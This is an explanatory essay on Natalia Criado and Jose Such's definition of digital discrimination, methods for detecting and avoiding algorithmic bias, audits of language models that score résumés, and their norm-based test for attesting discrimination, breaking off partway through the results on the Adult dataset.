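# Natalia Criado and Jose Such on digital discrimination

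## What Criado and Such mean by digital discrimination

Digital discrimination occurs when automated decisions leave some people worse off because of who they are. A computer program, often one that has learned its rules from past data, might turn down a loan or job application or set a price. Natalia Criado and Jose Such, two computer scientists then at King's College London, described the problem in a 2019 chapter called "Digital Discrimination", in *Algorithmic Regulation*, a collection that Yeung and Lodge (2019) edited for Oxford University Press.

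The chapter is about sixteen pages long. It introduces discrimination in general and its digital form, gives examples, surveys research on detecting and avoiding the problem, and ends with four unresolved issues: the socio-economic and cultural dimensions, legal and ethical frameworks, formal non-discrimination rules for computers, and automated certification. Criado and Such later addressed much of this list with Xavier Ferrer and other colleagues at King's, in papers that restate the chapter's definition. This account is based on those papers, published from 2019 to 2021, and not on the text of the chapter.

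### The legal background

Anti-discrimination law usually lists characteristics, such as race, gender or religion, that nobody may use as grounds for disadvantaging someone. Computer scientists call these protected attributes. The lists vary by country and by area of life. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination based on race, sex, national origin and religion, among other characteristics. The European Union sets its rules in several directives, including one from 2000 on race and ethnic origin.

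In *A Normative approach to Attest Digital Discrimination*, Criado, Ferrer and Such (2020) start from the legal distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute; the nearest American term is "disparate treatment". Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that disproportionately disadvantages one protected group, which Americans call "disparate impact". It requires neither bad intentions nor unconscious prejudice. The distinction matters in court because European and British law seldom let an employer justify direct discrimination, whereas an employer can defend a rule with indirect effects by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means.

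### The definition, piece by piece

Criado and Such define digital discrimination as automated decisions that treat people "unfairly, unethically or just differently" on the basis of their personal data. In *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019), Ferrer, Such and Criado credit this definition to the chapter and to an earlier paper by Such. They give income, education, gender, age, ethnicity and religion as examples of personal data.

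*Attesting Digital Discrimination Using Norms* (Criado, Ferrer and Such, 2021) uses "automated decisions" loosely, to include cases where an algorithm doesn't make the final decision. One of its motivating examples is software that informs parole decisions in the United States, which people ultimately make. This loose usage seems sensible to me, since a score that a busy official nearly always follows is hard to distinguish from a decision. But it leaves open how much human choice there may be between the program's output and the harm.

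The papers use the word "users" for both the people affected by a system's decisions and the organisations that run it, which can be confusing. The definition makes sense if "users" means the people the system decides about, including those who never used it, such as a job applicant rejected by hiring software.

Of the three adverbs in the definition, "just differently" nearly covers the other two. But a company that refuses every request for part-time work treats all its staff identically and may still be unfair to women. In *Responsible AI*, the slides for a talk, Criado Pacheco gives figures of 5.85 million women and 2.11 million men working part-time in the UK. "Unfairly" therefore covers cases of equal treatment that "differently" would miss. Most of the definition's problems arise because "just differently" has no obvious limit.

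The last element is personal data, rather than the protected attributes a lawyer would expect. The wording probably comes from privacy research. In *Privacy and Autonomous Systems*, Such (2017) treated discrimination as one of the risks of a system putting personal information to a secondary use. One of Such's examples, which need not involve a protected attribute, is a health-care robot that withholds a treatment from somebody with an unhealthy lifestyle.

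The 2020 paper also contains a second, much narrower definition. When Criado and colleagues build their test, they use "digital discrimination" to mean direct or indirect discriminatory acts based on the decisions of a machine-learning system, a program that learns its rules from examples. Unlike the broad definition, this one uses the law's list of protected attributes. They never mention the difference.

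### Explicit, implicit and indirect

Criado and Such keep the legal division but split direct discrimination into two kinds. Criado and colleagues illustrate this with a company's policies. If the company refuses to hire women with young children, the discrimination is explicit, because the excluded group is named in the rule.

Suppose the company instead refuses anyone who has had a career break in recent years. The new rule doesn't mention women or children, but it has much the same effect, because women with young children are statistically more likely to have had a recent break. Criado and Such call this implicit discrimination and still count it as direct discrimination. The career break is a proxy, meaning an input that carries information about a protected attribute without naming it.

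Criado and Such give the example of indirect discrimination by a company that awards promotions based only on customer satisfaction scores. They point to evidence that women get lower ratings than men whose objective performance is similar. Women therefore lose promotions even if the company wasn't thinking about gender when it chose the scores.

Criado and colleagues changed the examples in the 2021 journal version. The explicit rule now excludes foreign candidates, and the implicit rule excludes candidates with qualifications from foreign institutions. In the example of indirect discrimination, a company bans part-time work although it has no reason to refuse requests for it. The lack of a reason brings the example closer to the legal test, under which a neutral rule can be lawful if there is a good enough reason for it.

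### Two early cases

In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney published *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*. She searched for 2,184 personal names on two websites that carried Google ads and recorded whether the ads suggested an arrest record, for instance by showing "Arrested?" next to the person's name. On one of the sites, a name given mostly to black babies was 25% more likely to bring up such an ad than a name given mostly to white babies. Ferrer and colleagues note that this happened whether or not an arrest record existed for the name. Sweeney could not determine who was responsible. The advertiser supplied several versions of the text, and Google's software learned which version drew the most clicks, so the pattern may have come from the public's clicking habits.

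The other case concerns the rental site Airbnb. Edelman and Luca (2014), in *Digital Discrimination*, combined the photographs of all New York City hosts on the site with their prices and information about the quality of the rentals. Non-black hosts charged about 12% more than black hosts for an equivalent rental, and the gap remained after they controlled for everything a visitor to the site could see. Because the study was observational, features of the flats that the site did not show could in principle explain some of the gap.

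A later experiment, Edelman, Luca and Svirsky's *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy*, is harder to explain away because it compared hosts' answers to guests who were identical except for their names. Guests with distinctively African-American names were 16% less likely to be accepted than those with distinctively white names. The study covered about 6,400 listings in five American cities, according to Harvard Gazette's *When the ‘sharing economy’ doesn’t* (2015). The effect was strongest among hosts who had never had an African-American guest.

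The 2019 chapter has a section of examples, but its contents list names none of them, so it is unclear whether either case appears there. Ferrer and colleagues give the ad study as an example of digital discrimination. In a footnote, they exclude the Airbnb study from their use of the term because they consider it traditional discrimination that online information makes easier. They also exclude unequal access to the internet and digital technology, which is another common meaning of "digital discrimination".

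The reason for excluding Airbnb is that people choose whom to host and what to pay, while the platform shows them a name and a photograph. Žliobaitė (2015), in *What is digital discrimination?*, drew the same conclusion about the price study, because Airbnb does not control prices and so the discrimination comes from the crowd rather than the company. Edelman and colleagues hold the company more responsible, arguing that its design choices facilitate the discrimination.

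I doubt the boundary is as firm as the footnote suggests.

If a rental site ranked its listings by past bookings, guests' preferences would influence an automated decision about whose listings appear first, much as in Sweeney's case. The definition would then cover the ranking but not the individual refusals, even though both came from the same prejudice.

### How much "just differently" takes in

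Read literally, the term "digital discrimination" covers any automated decision that treats people differently on the basis of personal data. A music service discriminates in this sense when it recommends jazz to one listener and metal to another. So does every lender that charges more to borrowers with unstable incomes, which is what credit scores are for. Because the term covers both of these cases as well as the rejection of mothers, it isn't enough on its own to identify which decisions are objectionable.

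The 2019 and 2020 papers also include income and education among their examples of personal data. Neither is on Title VII's list, and an employer may normally prefer the better-educated candidate. The 2021 journal version names only gender, ethnicity and religion, "among others". But *Bias and Discrimination in AI*, a survey by Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues (2021), lists income and education as "protected characteristics". Their 2020 preprint has only "characteristics". Adding "protected" turns a loose description into a statement of law that is wrong in many jurisdictions and hard to reconcile with the survey's own summary of Title VII a few pages later.

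Still, the breadth of the definition has some merit. In *Price Discrimination, Algorithmic Decision-making, and European Non-discrimination Law*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) describes a shop that sets its prices by postcode. People in a wealthy area mostly give prices little attention, so the shop charges them more. A poor student who rents a room in the same street pays the higher price too. Neither a postcode nor being a poor person in a rich street is a protected attribute. Yet many people would find the student's treatment unfair, and a definition limited to legally protected attributes would not cover it. Zuiderveen Borgesius thinks that enforcing existing non-discrimination and data protection law would help in the short term, but that additional regulation is probably necessary in the long run.

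The student's case is also typical of how such systems sort people. The 2021 survey takes up the security scholar Matthias Leese's argument that data-driven profiling tends to produce arbitrary categories rather than the real communities the law is designed around. Online advertisers, for example, group people by their assumed interests, and Wachter (2019), in *Algorithmic bias within online behavioural advertising means public could be missing out*, finds gaps in how EU non-discrimination law covers this practice. The broad definition therefore works reasonably well for choosing which cases to examine, but it is far too wide to determine which of them are discriminatory.

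### Bias is not yet discrimination

Technical papers often use "bias" and "discrimination" interchangeably and assume that removing one removes the other. The survey *Bias and Discrimination in AI* separates them, which might narrow the definition of digital discrimination. A bias is a deviation from a standard. Some biases are harmless, and some are even necessary, because a program that found no differences between cases could not classify anything. Ferrer and colleagues had already given the example of a self-driving car biased towards safe driving, which departs from how people normally drive but discriminates against nobody.

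Biases can enter at several points. Designers may build them into a model, for instance by forcing a subjective judgement into fixed categories. Training data may record past prejudice or represent some groups badly. People may also use a sound algorithm on a population it wasn't designed for, or misread its output. Finding one of these biases is not enough to determine whether the result is discrimination.

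Criado and Such argue that whether an algorithm discriminates depends on the context in which it is used. They imagine one that favours young job applicants. In their view, it discriminates against older applicants unless the setting in which an employer uses it justifies hiring more young people. Counting how many young and old applicants got jobs cannot show whether the setting does.

This solves part of the problem. It brings in justification, and the survey also refers to groups at a "systematic disadvantage", so the music service would no longer count as discriminating. The student in the expensive street might still count as discriminated against, which seems right. But Criado and Such include neither element in their definition, so one has to add them from the survey. Appealing to context also leaves open who should judge the context and by what standard, which the survey acknowledges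 by listing "How Much Bias Is Too Much?" among its open challenges.

Using age as the example also makes the approach look easier than it is. Age is unusual because European and British law allow an employer to justify even direct age discrimination. An employer who argues that the context justified hiring more white people will normally fail, outside some narrow exceptions. For many attributes, whether discrimination can be justified depends heavily on whether it is direct or indirect.

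### When does a proxy make discrimination direct?

Criado and Such count the career break example as direct discrimination, though many lawyers would call it indirect. The philosopher Frej Klem Thomsen argued more generally, in *Three Lessons For and From Algorithmic Discrimination* (2023), that some conventional ways of distinguishing direct from indirect discrimination do not seem to apply to algorithms at all.

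The difficulty of applying the distinction between direct and indirect discrimination to algorithms is clearest if the distinction depends on intention. Suppose two employers reject applicants with career breaks, one to keep mothers out and the other in the honest belief that recent practice matters for the job. Their rules are identical, but one might say that the first discriminates directly and the second indirectly because their reasons differ. A trained model has no such reasons to inspect. It gives weight to career breaks because they helped to predict the right answer in past data.

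Criado and colleagues avoid the question by leaving out intention. In their formal version, discrimination is implicit when the inputs correlate with a protected attribute. But this creates a new problem for their own examples. If customers systematically give women lower ratings, the ratings also correlate with gender, so the promotion policy should count as implicit as well as indirect. It then differs from the career-break rule only in how strong the correlation is.

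Courts have used other tests. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the House of Lords considered a swimming pool that was free to people of state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. A man of 61 had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. A majority of the judges found direct sex discrimination, although the council had meant well, because the pension age itself differed by sex. The European Court of Justice applied a different test in *CHEZ* (2015), where a Bulgarian electricity company had mounted its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district and at normal height elsewhere. The court held that the practice could be direct discrimination if the company had adopted it for reasons connected with ethnic origin.

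A career-break rule in a trained model doesn't fit either judgment well. Plenty of women have never taken a break and some men have, so the proxy does not track sex in the way the pension age did. And unless somebody at the company chose or kept the input with women in mind, the reasoning in *CHEZ* hardly applies. The hard cases lie in between, such as a model that combines fifty inputs, each only weakly related to gender, and reconstructs gender almost perfectly. The two judgments don't settle whether that is close enough to the swimming pool case.

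The best defence of Criado and Such is that they sort problems by where to look for them. Explicit and implicit discrimination concern what goes into the system, and indirect discrimination concerns what comes out. An organisation can check both without knowing anyone's intentions. Ignoring intention has another advantage, because if only a mind could discriminate directly, an employer could escape the stricter rule by handing the decision to a machine. Human reasons are still part of the process, since somebody picked the inputs and somebody may have kept the model running after learning what it did.

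This reply seems to succeed as a guide to inspection, but it does not make the word "direct" legally accurate. An employer who learns that a career-break rule is "implicit direct discrimination" might conclude that the rule cannot be justified, when a court could well treat it as indirect and ask whether the job really required recent experience.

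## Why existing methods of detection and prevention fall short

Before a court can classify a career-break rule, somebody has to notice that a program is applying one. Researchers have been developing ways to find and remove such rules since about 2008, according to *Policy advice and best practices on bias and fairness in AI* by Alvarez, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues. Criado and Such build on many of these methods but think the hardest part of the problem remains unsolved.

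### Where discrimination enters

*Bias and Discrimination in AI* describes how bias can enter a system through its modelling, its training data or its use. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw jointly investigated Amsterdam's attempts to detect welfare fraud, which provide an example of each.

Modelling covers the designer's choices about what to predict and which information to predict it from. Criado Pacheco contrasts guessing someone's age from a photograph, which has a right answer, with sorting job applicants into good and bad, where the designer has to invent the categories. For years Amsterdam scored welfare applicants with a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Because its designers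 had included gender, this system would treat women and men differently even without bad data.

The city began designing a replacement, Smart Check, in 2019. It scored applications on 15 characteristics and left out gender, nationality, age and some obvious proxies such as postcodes. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. When analysts ran the first version in May 2022, it wrongly flagged people of non-Western nationality at almost twice the rate of Western nationals. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

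The city also checked its caseworkers and found that they erred in the opposite direction from the program, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often, so the program had not simply copied their prejudice. Caseworkers may have sent Dutch applicants to the investigators on weak evidence. Many of those investigations would then have found nothing wrong, and a program trained on the results would score similar people as low risk. This is a guess, but if it is right, a model can end up with the opposite of the bias in its training records.

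Finally, bias can enter when a system is used in a setting it does not suit. Smart Check learned from data on people the city had already chosen to investigate, but was then used to score ordinary applicants. The city corrected the first version and tried it on live applications, but some biases remained, including one against women, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025). The city scrapped the system. The change of population may not fully explain these biases, but it is the kind of mismatch the survey warns about.

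### How detection works

An inspector can read a program's internal logic or compare its inputs with its outputs. Most methods do the second because it doesn't require the source code.

The simplest tests compare groups. Statistical parity requires equal selection rates, so if four in five men get a mortgage, four in five women should too. Predictive parity requires that, among the people the program selected, the same share turn out well in each group. Calibration requires the program's probabilities to be accurate, so that of the people given a 70% chance of repaying, about 70% repay. Checking the last two requires data on real outcomes, which are often missing. A bank, for example, never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

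Other tests compare individuals. One, confusingly called "causal discrimination", requires the same decision for any two people who differ only in protected attributes. A program that is not given gender as an input automatically passes this test for gender, even if it rejects everyone who has had a career break. A more demanding test, "fairness through awareness", requires that the difference between two people's results be no larger than the difference between the people themselves. An expert has to define that difference, for example by deciding how close a woman with ten years' experience and a one-year break is to a man with ten unbroken years, and may bring in the prejudice that the test is meant to catch.

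Causal tests start from a diagram of what influences what. One arrow might run from gender to career breaks, and another from career breaks to rejection. The analyst can then estimate how a decision would have changed if the applicant's gender, and everything that follows from it, had been different. This comes closest to answering the question people usually care about, but the arrows have to be right, and often nobody knows enough to draw them.

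Researchers can avoid some of this by running an experiment. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes how Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés that differed only in the name. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more interview invitations than those with Black-sounding names. The chapter treats this mainly as a test of whether employers react to race itself. Because the paired résumés also shared features such as neighbourhood, the experiment probably underestimates how much irrelevant characteristics matter in practice.

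### Three routes to avoidance

Criado Pacheco sorts the remedies by what they change: the model of the problem, the data or the learning algorithm.

The easiest change to the model is to hide the protected attribute. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, tested this on four datasets by training a program with and without the attribute and measuring the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. When the program predicted high incomes from American census data, the gap between men and women was 16.48 percentage points with sex included and 16.65 without it. On Dutch census data, the gap fell from 34.91 to 17.92 points but was still large. The gaps remained because the other inputs carried enough information about sex.

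Preprocessing changes the data before the program learns from it. Kamiran and Calders explain one such method, reweighing, with ten job applicants. Four of the five men got a job but only two of the five women did, a gap of 40 percentage points. Half the applicants were women and six in ten got a job, so if sex and success were unrelated, 30% of the applicants (0.5 × 0.6) would be successful women. The actual share is 20%. Reweighing divides the expected share by the actual one, so each successful woman counts as 1.5 people.

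| Applicants | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women hired | 2 | 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5 | 3 |
| Women rejected | 3 | 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67 | 2 |
| Men hired | 4 | 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 | 3 |
| Men rejected | 1 | 0.20 / 0.10 = 2 | 2 |

In the weighted data, three of five women and three of five men are hired, and no one has altered a record. A program trained on these data should show a smaller gap, though the gap may not disappear. The method is now a standard part of AIF360, a free toolkit that IBM developed.

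The third route changes the algorithm's objective. It might minimise errors + λ × gap instead of errors alone, where λ is a number the designer picks. Setting λ to zero changes nothing, but with a large λ the program makes many more errors in order to close the gap. No calculation can settle the choice of λ, because it depends on how much accuracy the designer thinks a smaller gap is worth.

Kamiran and Calders calculated how much accuracy a program that reproduces past decisions perfectly must lose to narrow the gap. If the number of people hired stays fixed, each point taken off the gap lowers accuracy by at least 2 × (share of women) × (share of men) points. For the ten applicants that is half a point, so closing the 40-point gap lowers accuracy by 20 points, or two decisions in ten, with one more woman hired and one fewer man. Real programs are imperfect and can lose less accuracy by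 changing borderline cases first. On the American census data, one resampling method cut the gap from 16.48 to 3.32 points while accuracy fell only from 86.05% to 84.3%.

"Accuracy" here means agreement with the records. If the records are prejudiced, some of the lost accuracy is not a real loss, and Kamiran and Calders concede that insisting on high accuracy is then debatable.

In theory, the best way to trade accuracy against the gap between the two groups is to give them different pass marks, but this also raises a legal problem. The program would need each applicant's sex as an input to the decision, which Criado and Such would class as explicit direct discrimination. Kamiran and Calders rule out such use of a sensitive attribute in their own methods, partly because it is contradictory to use the attribute to make decisions independent of it.

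### Closed systems

Criado and Such first argue that a full check for discrimination is hard to carry out in practice. It would cover the model, the training data and the setting, but companies guard their code as a valuable asset and privacy rules protect the data. An outside auditor may not know where a system will be used.

Amsterdam was unusually open and published versions of its model, but European data protection law barred it from sharing how the system had scored real people. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by Lighthouse Reports, explains that the journalists instead sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals. Closed data can therefore still be audited if its owner cooperates.

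Organizations often don't check their own systems for discrimination. Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Both had access to their own systems, so secrecy explains only part of the failure to detect discrimination.

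### Two measures that cannot both hold

Criado and colleagues also complain that there are too many measures and that it takes an expert to read them. They point out that toolkits such as IBM's offer many statistics but assume that the user already knows machine learning. A clearer display would make the measures easier to read, but it would not help users choose between measures that contradict each other.

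Suppose a program checks benefit applications from two groups of 100 people. In group A, 50 applications contain errors, and in group B, 10 do. The program works equally well on both groups in the sense that it catches 80% of the faulty applications and wrongly flags 10% of the correct ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty applications caught | 40 of 50 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Correct applications wrongly flagged | 5 of 50 (10%) | 9 of 90 (10%) |
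| Flags that are right | 40 of 45 (89%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |

The program has equal error rates, a common measure of fairness, but it fails predictive parity badly. Someone it flags in group B is more likely than not to have done nothing wrong. To make 89% of the flags in group B right while still catching eight faulty applications, the program could wrongly flag only one of the 90 correct ones. An applicant in group A with a correct form would then be nine times as likely to face a pointless investigation as one in group B.

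Better engineering short of perfection won't remove the conflict. Let b be the share of faulty applications in a group, c the share of those that the program catches, and w the share of correct applications that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are right is then

c × b / (c × b + w × (1 − b)).

If c and w are the same in both groups but b differs, the result must differ too, unless the program never flags anyone wrongly or catches nobody.

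Amsterdam chose to equalise the burden of wrongful investigations. That is defensible for a welfare office, where an investigation can delay money that people need, but statisticians have no special authority to make that choice. The dispute over the COMPAS risk scores, which *How to evaluate automated decision systems* reviews, was partly about which errors to count. Experts can also disagree about the facts. Alvarez and colleagues cite an experiment in which 29 research teams examined the same data on footballers' skin colour and red cards and reached widely varying results.

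### A gap can have more than one explanation

Criado and Such's deepest objection is that a measured bias doesn't show whether anyone has suffered discrimination. Kamiran and Calders's table of ten job applicants illustrates this, apparently by accident, because it lists the type of job each person applied for. The three men and one woman who applied for board jobs all succeeded. In healthcare, one of the two men and the only woman succeeded. The other three women all applied for jobs in education and failed.

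Within each type of job, women did at least as well as men, and the 40-point gap comes entirely from which types of job people applied for. The example is invented, so it isn't evidence about hiring, but the same thing can happen in real data. The employer may have had no money for education jobs that year, or it may neglect posts that mostly women want, which could be indirect discrimination. Reweighing treats both cases the same way. Alvarez and colleagues also warn that using fairness methods without coordination may leave some protected groups worse off.

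Many tools let the user list acceptable reasons for a difference between groups, such as the type of job. This leaves the user to judge what is acceptable, which is an improvement only if they have thought about why, for example, the groups hold different types of job.

### The case for measuring anyway

Measurement is still useful. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call empirical testing vital, for reasons that Criado and Such's criticisms don't really affect. A good experiment can prove that discrimination exists and give a lower bound on how common it is. Repeated experiments can show whether it is declining. A meta-analysis that the textbook cites found no change in hiring discrimination against African Americans between 1989 and 2015, which would be hard to learn any other way.

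Tests can also show where to intervene. In one experiment, 38 trained testers bargained for cars at about 150 American dealerships, and Black men received final offers about $1,100 higher than white men. The researchers found strong evidence that the main source of the difference was the dealers, rather than the owners or other customers. In Amsterdam, the same kind of measurement revealed bias in both the program and the caseworkers, who wrongly flagged women more often. Without such measurements, the city would have kept its human system without knowing about this bias.

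The textbook nevertheless warns against treating a passed test as proof of fairness. In Smart Check, for example, the city reweighted its training data after the first bad results, giving less weight to non-Western applicants with meaningful errors and more to Western ones. Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were then equally likely to be wrongly flagged. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register listed "equivalence" among the pilot's advantages and referred to the bias analysis, but the pilot later showed that some biases remained.

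According to Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, a report by Hilde Weerts for the Dutch human rights institute similarly concluded that assessing bias alone may not be enough to evaluate the risk of discrimination, so a regulator should consider the wider context. A failed test is therefore more informative than a passed one, because it reveals a specific gap to explain, while a pass covers only the groups, measure and data that the tester chose.

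### Language models that read applications

Most of these methods are designed for a table with a row for each person and a column for each characteristic. A language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, can instead score the full text of a résumé. Researchers have responded by adapting the old experiment with names.

In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. The researchers assigned the candidates' gender and race at random. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but gave Black men lower scores. With a fixed pass mark, the differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points.

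That gap and the 50% gap in the earlier résumé experiment are on different scales. Employers in that experiment called back roughly 10% of applicants with white-sounding names and 6.5% of those with Black-sounding names, which is also a gap of about three percentage points. The outcomes differ, so it would be rash to rank the models against the employers, but also rash to dismiss the models' bias as negligible.

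Earlier studies had suggested that telling a model not to discriminate could remove the bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, even when models were told not to discriminate, with Black candidates favoured over white candidates and women over men.

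The two audits had opposite results for Black men, although both included GPT-4o. The models and tasks differed, so both results could be right. But an employer can't assume that a model that passes an audit under one set of instructions will pass under another, which makes use in an unsuitable setting a bigger worry than it was for a fixed scoring program. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both audits, so the figures are a poor guide to current products.

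Hiding the protected attribute is even less promising with free text. There is no column to delete, and Karvonen and Marks found that models could pick up demographic information from cues as slight as the college someone attended. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of the resulting bias. Reweighing is mostly unavailable too, because an employer who rents a model cannot reweight its training text. Karvonen and Marks did reduce the bias by finding the patterns inside the models that correspond to race and gender and neutralising them, which brought the differences between groups below 2.5% in every case. But this requires access to the model's internals, which sellers of closed models don't normally give customers.

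The complaint about closed systems has weakened in one respect, however. Anyone with a modest budget can test a language model without seeing its code or training data by sending it 361,000 fictitious job applications, too many to send to human recruiters. A lay reader can also understand the resulting gap in scores fairly easily.

The objection that a measured bias may have an innocent explanation is also much weaker when two résumés differ only in the name, because no difference in qualifications can account for the scores. The objection returns with real applicants, whose education and work histories differ along with their names, so an employer who sees that the model has picked fewer women still has to find out why.

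## A test that checks algorithms against anti-discrimination rules

Criado, Ferrer and Such built a test that lets an employer state which reasons for a gap between groups are acceptable, and checks the algorithm against every rule the employer has not waived. They presented it at a workshop in 2020 and extended it for a journal in 2021. They intended it for public organisations that want to save money by delegating decisions to an algorithm but need some assurance that it won't break anti-discrimination law.

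The test lists the rules an algorithm breaks rather than giving a page of fairness measures, because the people running it may have no training in statistics. This process, which Criado and Such call attestation, doesn't repair a system that fails.

### What the test needs

The user describes the system in terms of four things. In the papers' running example, a lender sorts applicants into high and low credit risks.

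| Part | Symbol | Credit example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs the system uses | I | Age, job, salary |
| Protected attributes | P | Gender, age |
| Outcome | O | High or low risk |
| Decision record | DS | One row per past applicant, with all of the above |

An attribute can be both an input and protected, as age is here. The record must include the protected attributes even if the system never receives them, which can be a serious obstacle. A bank that doesn't know its customers' ethnicity can't run the test for ethnicity, and *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (2025) points out that European data protection law prohibits collecting such data in most cases.

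### The three norms

The rules, or norms, use deontic logic, a formal language for what is forbidden and permitted. F(...) means that something is forbidden and P(...) that it is permitted. If A is any protected attribute, the norms are:

- **Explicit:** F(A ∈ I). The system may not use A as an input.
- **Implicit:** F(A is a function of I). The inputs may not reveal A between them.
- **Indirect:** F(A ↓ p, o). No group p may receive outcome o disproportionately rarely.

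"Disproportionately rarely" has an exact meaning. A group violates the third norm if

Pr(O = o | A = p) < x × (the highest such probability for any group),

where x is a number between 0 and 1 that the user picks. With x at 0.8, if the best-placed group gets loans 50% of the time, any group below 40% triggers a violation.

The program generates the norms from the lists of attributes. In the credit example, it generates 20: two explicit, two implicit and 16 indirect. Four of the indirect norms cover gender (two groups times two outcomes) and 12 cover age (six ten-year bands times two outcomes).

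The test relies mostly on ordinary statistics, and the logic mainly provides a readable way to state the results. The logic also defines how the rules relate to each other. For example, a system that takes gender as an input breaks the explicit norm and trivially breaks the implicit one too, so the program reports only the explicit violation. Other researchers have since made greater use of deontic logic. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes how Priya and Rao added rules about time and used automated theorem proving to check fairness properties of a loan-prediction system and of COMPAS, an American program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending.

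### Exceptions

Some differences in treatment are lawful, so the user can enter permissions that switch off particular norms. A school may consider religion when it hires a religion teacher, which requires an exception to an explicit norm. A fire service may use fitness tests even though the results correlate with gender, which requires an exception to an implicit norm. For the indirect norm, Criado and colleagues use the example of Uber, where women drivers earn less on average, but experience and the time and place of rides could explain the gap.

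A program that is permitted to use an attribute openly may also use its proxies, but unequal outcomes need separate permission. An employer could therefore let a program use gender to recruit more women, and the test would still flag any group that had much worse outcomes.

An earlier method, by Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, also accepted this kind of expert knowledge, but it inferred classification rules from the data. Criado and colleagues' test doesn't need such rules, which may be impossible to extract from a complicated system.

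### How the program runs

1. It generates the norms.
2. For each protected attribute that the user has not permitted as an input, it checks whether the system uses it. If so, it records an explicit violation, provisionally marks it "inconsequential", and drops the implicit norm for that attribute.
3. For each remaining attribute without a permission for open use, it looks for the smallest sets of inputs that reveal the attribute. It records an implicit violation, again provisionally inconsequential, unless the user has permitted that set or part of it.
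4. It compares the groups' rates for every outcome, skipping any comparison the user has exempted. If a group falls short, it records an indirect violation and upgrades any provisional violation for the same attribute to "consequential".
5. It reports all the violations, together with the exceptions and the value of x.

The workshop paper's pseudocode differs from its prose at step 3, and the list above follows the prose. As printed, the pseudocode would look for proxies only where the user had already permitted open use of the attribute, which must be a mistake.

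The printed code also reverses the prose rule about parts of a set, though this mistake may be an improvement. Suppose salary and career breaks together reveal gender, but neither does alone. Permission to use salary would then excuse using both under the prose rule, but not under the printed code.

### The settings

The program finds proxies using normalised mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). Criado and colleagues treat a score of 0.6 or more as a strong correlation.

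That is a very high bar. Suppose, in a case neither paper considers, that half of a firm's applicants are women, and 90% of the women but only 10% of the men have had a career break. Someone who guessed each applicant's gender from the break would be right nine times in ten. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47, so the mutual information is only 0.53, which is too low to violate the implicit norm. In any realistic workforce the link is much weaker. The authors' own textbook case of implicit discrimination would therefore not violate that norm, although its effects might still violate the indirect norm.

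The measure also compares two variables at a time. If the program checks inputs one by one, as the description suggests, it will miss cases where fifty inputs are each weakly related to someone's gender but together reveal it.

For the indirect norm, x is 0.8. This value comes from the four-fifths rule in the hiring guidelines that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other agencies adopted in 1978. The rule treats a group's selection rate as a sign of disparate impact if it is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

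The EEOC now plans to rescind the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the agency projected final action for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and said that the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. The guidelines were never binding in the way a statute is, because Title VII lets the agency make binding rules only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting, as EEOC (2026) acknowledges in its regulatory plan. The program would run as before after rescission, since x is a setting, but its users would need a better reason for choosing 0.8 than an agency's past use of it.

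A gap must also be significant at the usual 5% level in a chi-squared test, meaning that chance alone would be unlikely to produce it. If a small firm hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio of hiring rates is 0.6, but the sample is far too small for the gap to be significant, so the program reports nothing.

### Results on three datasets

Criado and colleagues tried the test on three datasets that fairness researchers often use. Adult records whether people in an American survey earned more than $50,000. German Credit classifies borrowers as good or bad risks, and the third contains COMPAS scores.

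In the Adult case, they imagined a system with eight inputs, including education, occupation and working hours. The protected attributes included gender, race, native country and marital status. They permitted differences by age because age is associated with experience and seniority.

| | Men | Women | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21,790 | 10,771 | |
| Above $50,000 | 6,662 (30.6%) | 1,179 (10.9%) | 0.36 |
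| $50,000 or less | 15,128 (69.4%) | 9,592 (89.1%) | 0.78 |

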